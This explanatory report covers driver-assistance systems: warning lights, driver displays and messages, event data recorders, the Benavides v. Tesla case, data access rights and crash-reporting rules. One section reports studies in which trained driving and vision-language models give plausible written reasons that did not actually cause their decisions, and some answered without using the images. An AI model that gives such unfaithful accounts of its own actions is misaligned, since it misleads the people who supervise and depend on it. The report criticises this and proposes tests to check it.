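The carmakers had a point, because the wording leaves some common situations unclear. Mud on a radar sensor is plainly an obstruction, but low sun can blind a camera for ten seconds without covering or damaging it. On the wet road in the earlier example, a car needs 50 m instead of 28 m to stop from 80 km/h, so it could not pass the dry-road test. The light would probably stay off, though, because nothing has broken and the software may not have adjusted anything.

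If a manufacturer interprets "malfunction" broadly, the light may come on so often in ordinary bad weather that drivers ignore it, but a narrow interpretation may leave it off when emergency braking can do little. A test procedure would at least make cars comparable. NHTSA now seems to accept this, since its November 2026 proposal would add a procedure for checking malfunction detection.

UNECE gives sensor blockage and misalignment as examples of failures that a combined assistance system must be able to detect. The approval authority must also simulate a fault in at least one unit and check the response. This modest test could expose unnoticed sensor faults like those IIHS reported to NHTSA. The car may still miss a fault, so an unlit warning light doesn't guarantee that there is none.

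### How drivers explain their cars to themselves

Drivers who get no explanation tend to invent one. In *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 US drivers for 45 to 90 minutes each about how they made sense of their cars. All had owned their car for at least six months, and 12 drove Teslas.

Their theories sometimes contradicted each other. One Tesla driver believed his car stopped on busy streets because it sensed too many things at once. A Polestar driver thought his car could not keep going on empty roads in Montana because it needed a steady supply of things to sense. Another driver had concluded that his car avoided only objects that looked like traffic cones.

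Some of these theories help drivers even if they are technically wrong. At a construction site, one driver's car followed a lane line that ran under a concrete barrier. He now takes control whenever he sees this, which is the right decision whatever the software is doing. Other theories could be dangerous. One driver's car had swerved around a deer but driven straight through large boxes and potholes. If he concluded that the car reliably avoids deer, he would be relying on a single event.

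Unexplained braking was the hardest behaviour for drivers to understand. One suspected that the shadows of overpasses caused it, and another wondered whether the camera had mistaken something for a hole in the road. Drivers also learned little from the names of driving modes, such as "Chill" and "Mad Max", and had to try each mode to find out what it changed.

Drivers also learned little from reporting problems. Only one driver described using a button in the car that sends a recording to the manufacturer's engineers. When the car later handled a gravel road better, he could only guess that his recordings had contributed.

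Perry and Ammari conclude that drivers lack the information to check their own theories. The interviews make this plausible, but the researchers did not compare the theories with the owner's manuals or the software, so they cannot show how many were wrong or how often the manual contained the answer. They recruited partly through social media and at charging stations, so their participants may think about their cars more than most owners do.

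### Displays of what the car detects and plans

A display can replace some of drivers' guesswork by showing which objects the car has detected and its planned path. It is most useful when the car misses a hazard and gives no warning. A driver might then notice that a pedestrian has no box around them on the display, or that the planned path runs through a parked car.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested this idea in a driving simulator with 48 drivers aged 23 to 42, all familiar with driver assistance. One group had no extra display. The others saw information projected onto the view ahead: coloured boxes around detected objects, a green line showing the planned path for the next three to five seconds, or both. Half the drivers in each group drove by day and half at night.

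Every driver experienced six silent failures. In three, the hazard, such as a construction zone, was visible early. In the other three, something hid it at first, such as a parked car in front of a pedestrian. The boxes that should have marked the hazard were missing, or the green line led into it, or both.

The boxes raised drivers' ratings of their own awareness of the situation by 0.61 points compared with no display. The average rating was 5.2 out of 7. Also showing the planned path removed most of this gain, lowering ratings by 0.45 points compared with the boxes alone. The researchers suspect that the combination overloaded drivers.

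More worryingly, showing the planned path increased drivers' trust in the system. Trust was about 16 points higher with the path alone than with no display, and 21 points higher with both, when the average rating was 46. Drivers gave these ratings after the car had failed to respond to a hazard, yet Wang and colleagues treat the increase as a success in building trust. A display that makes people trust a failing system more works against its purpose, unless it also makes them intervene more often.

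In the experiment, drivers took over successfully in 186 of the 218 analysed events, and the type of display had no significant direct effect on success. Light and visibility mattered much more. Drivers took control about 0.6 seconds later at night and about 1.1 seconds later when hazards were hidden.

Wang and colleagues did find an indirect link, in which the displays raised awareness and drivers with higher awareness took over more successfully. However, drivers rated their awareness after each event, once they knew how it had ended, and someone who has just avoided a pedestrian may remember being more alert than they were. With only twelve drivers per display, the experiment had a 43 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so its failure to find a direct effect is not strong evidence against the displays either.

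The paper's discussion describes drivers as more aware at night than by day, but its tables show the opposite. The proposed "night-time vigilance effect" should therefore not guide display design until someone repeats the experiment.

### Messages that give an action or a reason

A car can tell its driver what it is doing, why, or both. In *Why did my car just do that?* (2015), Jeamin Koo and colleagues compared these messages in a simulator study of 64 drivers. Before the car braked by itself, some drivers heard that it was braking, some heard that there was an obstacle ahead, some heard both, and some heard nothing.

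Drivers who were told only what the car was doing drove worst. Those who were told only why drove better and liked the message more. One likely explanation is that drivers can already feel the braking, while "obstacle ahead" directs their attention to the road. Giving both messages led to the safest driving but also caused more negative feelings.

A spoken reason suits gentle braking better than emergency braking. At 50 km/h, a car that reaches UNECE's threshold for an imminent collision is 1.4 seconds from the obstacle, and a two-word message would take up much of that time. Koo and colleagues' messages were also always correct, which a real car cannot guarantee.

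For *What Did My Car Say?* (2025), Robert Kaufman and colleagues showed 232 people simulated drives in which some of the car's explanations were wrong. People who received wrong explanations rated the car's driving ability lower, although the driving was identical. This suggests that people judge a car's driving partly by its explanations, so a convincing explanation might also make poor driving look competent.

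Vague explanations can hide a car's errors. In *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024), Daniel Omeiza and colleagues gave 39 people in a simulator either general or specific explanations of an automated car's actions. People became more anxious when specific explanations revealed that the car had misidentified something. This may be unpleasant for a passenger, but a driver who has to supervise the car needs to know about such errors.

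Information about uncertainty can help drivers respond but also distract them. In a simulator study of 59 Swedish drivers, Tove Helldin and colleagues (2013) continuously showed some of them how well an automated car could cope with snow. These drivers trusted the car less and took control faster when necessary. They also spent more time looking away from the road, perhaps because they relied on the display to alert them. Looking away may be acceptable in a car that can drive itself for a while, but not with combined assistance.

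### Whether an explanation gives the real cause

Koo and colleagues wrote their messages themselves, and Wang and colleagues drew the boxes and paths to match each planned failure. Drivers in both experiments could rely on the display to match what the simulated car was doing, but in a real car someone has to check that it does.

If a system follows written rules, its explanation for braking is fairly easy to check. If it brakes when the time to collision falls below a threshold, the software can report that threshold and the object that triggered the braking. Even if the camera mistook a shadow for a car, the report still gives the real cause of the braking.

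A trained driving model may have no single rule to report, but developers can train it, or a second model, to produce an explanation such as "slowing down for the pedestrian". For *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Jinkyu Kim and colleagues had people watch recorded drives and write down what the car was doing and why. These viewers had not driven the cars, so they supplied plausible reasons. A model trained on these explanations also learns to give plausible reasons, whether or not they caused its decision.

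*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) describes tests of twelve models that answer questions about road scenes in words. The models often gave plausible answers even when the researchers had degraded or removed the images. They had evidently used general knowledge about traffic or hints in the question rather than the images.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) examines models that write out their reasoning before planning a car's path. Removing the reasoning hardly worsened the planned paths, while removing information about the car's own motion and route made them much worse. The written reasoning therefore contributed little to the decision it was supposed to explain.

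Nvidia reported in 2025 that further training had made the written reasoning of its driving model Alpamayo-R1 37 per cent more consistent with the model's actions. But reasoning that is consistent with an action may not describe what caused it. For example, a model could brake because the car ahead is braking, while its written reasoning gives the cause as a pedestrian who is also there.

Testers can check a car's stated reason for slowing down by removing the supposed cause. If the stated reason on a test track is a pedestrian, they should repeat the run without the pedestrian dummy. If the car still slows down just as often, the pedestrian was not the main reason. Testers need several runs with the dummy and several without it, because a trained model's responses can vary.

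These experiments are a good reason not to treat a generated sentence as evidence of what the car detected, although they used research models and so do not give an error rate for any car on sale. A planned path on a display is easier to verify, because the driver can see whether the car follows it.

### Checking a manual and a display

For the manual and the advertising, these checks need only the documents and the car's software version:

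| Question | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|
| Up to what speed can the system avoid a stationary vehicle? | The manual contains only a general warning |
| Which system boundaries can the car not detect? | All the limits appear in one list |
| Which inputs override each system, and how can the driver switch it off? | One description covers several systems that work differently |
| Do the manual, dashboard and advertising use the same names? | The driver cannot match a symbol to a chapter |
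| Does the manual cover the installed software? | An update has changed the car's behaviour but not the manual |
| Does the advertising match the driver's duties? | The small print contradicts the main claim |

For the display, a tester needs a closed track, a soft target and volunteers who do not know the car:

| Test | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|
| Let volunteers look at the display for one second | They cannot tell whether assistance is active or in stand-by |
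| Let the system announce a lane change | Volunteers cannot stop it before the car reaches the line |
| Cover or misalign one sensor at a time | The car gives no warning, or gives it only after a long drive |
| Place a target that the car fails to detect | The display looks the same as on an empty road |
| Remove the object that the car gave as its reason | The car does the same thing and gives the same reason |
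| Compare volunteers' responses to failures with and without the display | Trust rises, but they do not intervene sooner or more often |

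## What can be found out after an intervention or a crash

When a car brakes for no apparent reason and another runs into it, the drivers often disagree about the cause. Settling the dispute requires finding out what the car recorded, who holds the record and whether it explains the braking.

In the earlier example, two cars are travelling at 100 km/h, 20 m apart. The front car brakes automatically at 8 m/s², and the driver behind brakes just as hard one second later. The cars collide three seconds after the first braking began, at a closing speed of 29 km/h. The front driver blames the car for braking, while the driver behind suspects that the front driver stamped on the brake.

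### What the event data recorder stores

The first place to look is the event data recorder, a small memory usually located in the airbag control unit. It saves the last few seconds of data only when triggered. Under both US and UN rules, the usual trigger is a speed change of at least 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds, or the firing of an airbag.

Braking alone cannot trigger the recorder. At 8 m/s², a car loses only 4.3 km/h in 0.15 seconds, and triggering the recorder would take almost 15 m/s². A false activation that ends without a collision therefore normally leaves nothing in the recorder. This may explain why the Cupra that twice stopped on a motorway had no recorded event, as its owner learned.

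In the example, the collision changes each car's speed by about 14 km/h if the cars weigh the same, so both recorders should save the event. They might not save it if the closing speed were below about 16 km/h.

American recorders have traditionally stored the five seconds before a crash, with two readings a second. That covers all three seconds of braking in the example. But if the front car stops completely and stands for more than 1.5 seconds before the other car hits it, the recording misses the start of the braking. In December 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule extending the period to 20 seconds with ten readings a second, but this does not help owners of existing cars.

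The required fields include speed, accelerator position, seat belt use and whether the driver pressed the brake pedal. An investigator can learn a good deal by combining them:

| What the recorder shows while speed falls sharply | Likely explanation | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Brake pedal not pressed | The car braked by itself | Which system braked, and for what |
| Brake pedal pressed | The driver braked, or joined in automatic braking | Who braked first, if the two were less than half a second apart |
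| Accelerator pressed | The driver tried to override the braking | Whether the press was firm enough to count |

Even the brake field needs care, because in some cars automatic braking moves the pedal and the switch registers this as a press.

The EU's General Safety Regulation has required a recorder in all new cars and vans since July 2024. The recorder must store data including the state of the car's safety systems and whether they activated. A European recorder may therefore show that emergency braking intervened, which the data fields required in the US do not.

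Neither kind has to record what the system reacted to. The camera or radar unit that detects objects may send only a braking command to the rest of the car. Regulators designed the recorder mainly to study how crashes injure people, which doesn't require knowing that, for example, a shadow set off the brakes.

In letters sent in April, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026) asked NHTSA to require recorders in all new cars capable of combined assistance to cover their assistance systems, including emergency braking and driver monitoring. They would record whether each system was available and engaged, whether it would not activate, what alerts it gave and any faults. Availability matters because the board also asked Ford to ensure that emergency braking is on whenever BlueCruise is in use.

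These fields would show which system acted in the example, but not whether it had mistaken a shadow for a car. The board had already asked for data on automated control systems in 2017, and has now closed those requests as "Unacceptable Action".

### Manufacturers' logs and video

A manufacturer's own log can contain much more, such as the assistance mode, the driver's steering torque, the objects the software was tracking and a short video. No general rule specifies what it must contain. The car may overwrite it within hours or send it to the manufacturer's server, and the owner may have turned off data sharing.

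Logs are most useful together with video. If the log records a stationary vehicle 40 m ahead and dashcam video shows a clear road, an investigator can establish that the car braked for a vehicle that wasn't there.

To find out why the software made that mistake, engineers can rerun the same version on the stored sensor data. They can then remove the shadow from the images and see whether the software still commands braking. Usually only the manufacturer can do this, because the test requires both the original software and the data.

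Data can be valuable even when it is less detailed. After the fatal BlueCruise crash in San Antonio, the NTSB used data from the Ford to establish that the driver had been using the system. Investigators had Ford's cooperation because the company was a party to the investigation, an arrangement that a private owner doesn't have.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known dispute over such data arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h). It hit a parked SUV that Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside. Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Angulo was severely injured.

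Her family and Angulo sued Tesla and accused it of withholding the data the car saved around the crash. According to an August 2025 report in The Washington Post, Tesla had said it did not have this data. A hacker working for the plaintiffs recovered data from the car's Autopilot computer, which showed that the car had sent a package of crash data to Tesla's servers within minutes and then deleted its own copy. Tesla later found the package on its servers. Its lawyer told the court that the company had believed it did not have the data, and Tesla denied hiding it.

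The plaintiffs used the data to argue that the car had detected the obstacle but had neither braked nor warned McGee in time. Tesla said McGee alone was to blame because he was speeding, was not watching the road, and had overridden Autopilot by keeping his foot on the accelerator. It also said that no car in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

Both descriptions can be true, because a car can detect an obstacle while the driver's foot prevents it from braking. The log helps establish both facts, but the jury still had to decide whether Tesla should have designed the system differently or warned drivers better.

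In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. It awarded 19.5 million dollars to Benavides Leon's estate, 23.1 million to Angulo and 200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence more than supported it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

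Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In July 2026 several organisations filed briefs on its side:

- Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) presents the argument that the punitive award has no legal basis, since the jury held the driver primarily responsible.
- The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups object to a duty to fit non-standard features, according to U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).
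- Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. Based on the 42.6 million dollars that Tesla has to pay in compensation, that would be about 128 million.

The appeal was still pending in August 2026. The plaintiffs could get the data only because they had a lawsuit, the car's computer and an expert who could read it, whereas most people in a minor rear-end collision have none of these.

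### What drivers may demand

In the United States, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data in an event data recorder the property of the vehicle's owner or lessee. Others generally need consent or a court order to access it, with exceptions such as federal safety investigations and emergency medical care. Manufacturers must ensure that a tool for reading the recorder is commercially available, so an owner can pay a specialist to retrieve the data.

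The act covers only the recorder. For logs and video on a manufacturer's server, an American owner has to rely on state privacy laws such as California's, on the company's policy or on a lawsuit.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people request a copy of their personal data from whoever controls it. The company normally has one month to reply and can take two more if the request is complex. A log that the manufacturer can link to the driver counts as personal data, even if it consists only of speeds and pedal positions. Someone who borrowed the car may have to prove that they were driving.

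The EU Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives users of connected products a further right to the data those products generate. An owner can also have the manufacturer send the data to an insurer or a garage. The right covers raw data and data prepared for use, if the manufacturer can readily obtain it, but not information that software has inferred from it. A manufacturer may argue that it must provide the braking force but not the software's inference that there was a "stationary vehicle ahead", which would leave the owner with a record of the braking but no reason for it.

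Under the Data Act, a manufacturer can demand confidentiality for data that contains trade secrets, but it may refuse access only in exceptional cases, when it can show that serious economic damage is highly likely. A legal right of access doesn't help if the car never stored the data or has already overwritten it.

EU law prohibits the event data recorder from storing anything that identifies the vehicle or its owner, and gives national authorities access to its data for accident research and analysis. National law largely determines whether the data can help decide a dispute between two drivers. In Peyrache's case, the obstacle was the cost of the examination, which none of these rights would have covered.

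In the example, the driver in front should ask the manufacturer in writing to preserve all data from the car and the manufacturer's servers, giving the exact time of the crash. It is also worth photographing the software version before the car installs an update. The driver behind has no comparable right to data about someone else's car and would usually need a court order to get it.

### What manufacturers must report

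Authorities can also learn of a crash from the manufacturer. UN Regulation No. 171 requires manufacturers to report a "safety-critical occurrence", which UNECE defines as a collision with combined assistance switched on or in stand-by, in which someone needs medical assistance or the car's airbags or similar protection deploy. Manufacturers must also report such a crash if the system was on or in stand-by at any time in the five seconds before it.

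After a first notification, which may contain little more than the time, place and type of crash, the manufacturer investigates whether the system was involved. If the system probably contributed, the manufacturer must tell the approval authority what it intends to change. If a change is necessary, the authority informs its counterparts in other countries.

The United States has relied on a standing order to named companies since 2021. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025. It differs from the UN rules in several ways:

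| | UN Regulation No. 171 | NHTSA's order for combined assistance |
|---|---|---|
| When the system was in use | At the crash or up to 5 s before | At the crash or up to 30 s before |
| Consequences that require a report | Injury needing medical assistance, or deployment of the car's airbags or similar protection | Death, transport to hospital, an airbag deployment in any vehicle involved, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user |
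| First report | "As soon as practical" | Within five calendar days |
| Distance driven with the system | Reported to the authority at least once a year | Not required |
| Publication | Not required | Monthly, with some information removed |

A crash that happens ten seconds after the driver takes over falls outside the UN limit but inside the American one. The longer period includes more crashes in which the system played no part, but also more in which the driver took over too late to recover.

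NHTSA's order covers crashes that a car contributes to by braking, even if the car doesn't hit anything. An allegation is enough for the order to apply, and the manufacturer has to act on information from any source, including a lawsuit or a news report. Companies that fail to report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day.

Yet the collision in the example might never appear in the data. The manufacturer does not have to report it if nobody goes to hospital and no airbag deploys, even if both cars have to be towed. It also does not have to report a crash in which emergency braking was the only assistance operating. Regulation No. 171 has the same gap because it covers only combined assistance. These rules therefore miss many of the events behind the complaints about phantom braking.

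Manufacturers also cannot report crashes they don't know about. The Truth About Cars' *NTSB Blames Ford BlueCruise In Fatal Crashes, Asks For Federal Oversight* quotes the NTSB as saying that, without required recording, manufacturers often lack the information they need to comply with crash-reporting rules. The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require new cars with combined assistance to notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes automatically.

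In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May, NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged. It rejected proposals to add near misses, successful interventions and distance driven, mainly because of the extra work for companies. It expects about 3,700 reports a year on combined assistance. The order runs until April 2028. NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation, although Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) mentions no such proposal among the agency's autumn projects.

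### Software that changes after purchase

An investigator also has to know which software the car was running. A manufacturer can change a braking threshold or replace a trained network wirelessly overnight, and the car may respond differently to the same bridge the next morning. The 2021 Tesla recall for false braking, for example, followed a software update. A test done after a later update can't establish whether the older version caused a crash.

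UNECE requires an identifier, the R171SWIN, for the software that matters to the approval of combined assistance. The manufacturer must either store the identifier in the car or declare to the authority which software versions belong to which approval. In both cases, the approval form must explain how to read the identifier or the version.

The identifier links a car to an approval but does not describe what changed. Two cars with the same identifier can also behave differently because of their settings, maps or sensor alignment. In their yearly reports, manufacturers must give separate figures for the periods before and after a significant change. The authority could then see, for example, that automatic shutdowns had doubled after an update. The required figures do not include false braking, so a similar rise in false braking might go unnoticed.

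UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates, requires manufacturers to tell users the purpose of an update and any changes to the vehicle's functions before it is installed. A notice that reads "Improved emergency braking" might satisfy this requirement, but the driver could not tell from it whether the car now brakes earlier. It would be more useful for the manufacturer to tell the driver that the car may brake sooner for pedestrians at night and, if tests have shown it, to expect more unnecessary braking.

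American owners have no general federal right to such a notice. But an update that corrects a safety defect counts as a recall, even if the car installs it automatically. The manufacturer must then notify owners, and NHTSA publishes the recall documents.

### Whether to publish thresholds and logs

NHTSA publishes the crash reports it receives, but companies may claim that three fields are confidential: the version of the assistance system, whether the car was within the system's boundaries, and the written account of the crash. If the version is withheld, outsiders cannot check whether an update made crashes more common. They also may not be able to tell which car braked first in a rear-end collision without the written account.

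Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objects to redactions in crash reports, particularly in the written accounts, which can help researchers understand how a crash occurred. NHTSA answers that the law prevents it from releasing confidential business information, and that it will keep reviewing what companies have marked as confidential. Companies must justify each confidentiality claim, and in the written account they may mark only the confidential passages.

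Trade secrecy is a good reason to protect source code, training data and the details of how a network works, but a weaker reason to hide the time to collision at which a car starts braking, since a competitor can buy the car and measure that on a track. The software's version number reveals even less about how the system works.

Another reason to keep some thresholds from the public is that some drivers would exploit them. If manufacturers published exactly how long a car tolerates inattention, some drivers would look at a phone for almost that long. This objection doesn't apply to publishing the highest speed at which the car can stop for a stationary vehicle.

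Privacy is a reason not to publish complete logs online. A time and a location can identify the driver even without a name, and video shows people who never agreed to be filmed. These risks do not justify withholding the log from the driver it concerns or from a court, which can limit who else sees it.

Crash data can also be misread. In late 2024, Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes* cited a Reuters report that Tesla considered the data misleading. Tesla had reported more than 1,500 crashes and accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal ones. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that Tesla has more cars with driver assistance on the road and collects more crash data in real time than other companies.

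Suppose the cars of two manufacturers drive the same distance and have 100 reportable crashes each. One manufacturer receives automatic crash reports from its cars and learns of 90. The other relies on customers and lawsuits and learns of 30. In the published data, the first manufacturer's cars look three times as dangerous. NHTSA warns that these data are an early-warning tool and do not support direct comparisons.

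Correcting the comparison would require the distance driven with each system and a uniform way of learning about crashes, such as the automatic notification the NTSB wants. Publishing less data would not correct it. Manufacturers with approval under Regulation No. 171 already have to report the distance to the authority, so they can hardly claim that it is impossible to calculate. The American public can currently see crash data but not the distances driven, while European authorities receive both and do not have to publish either.
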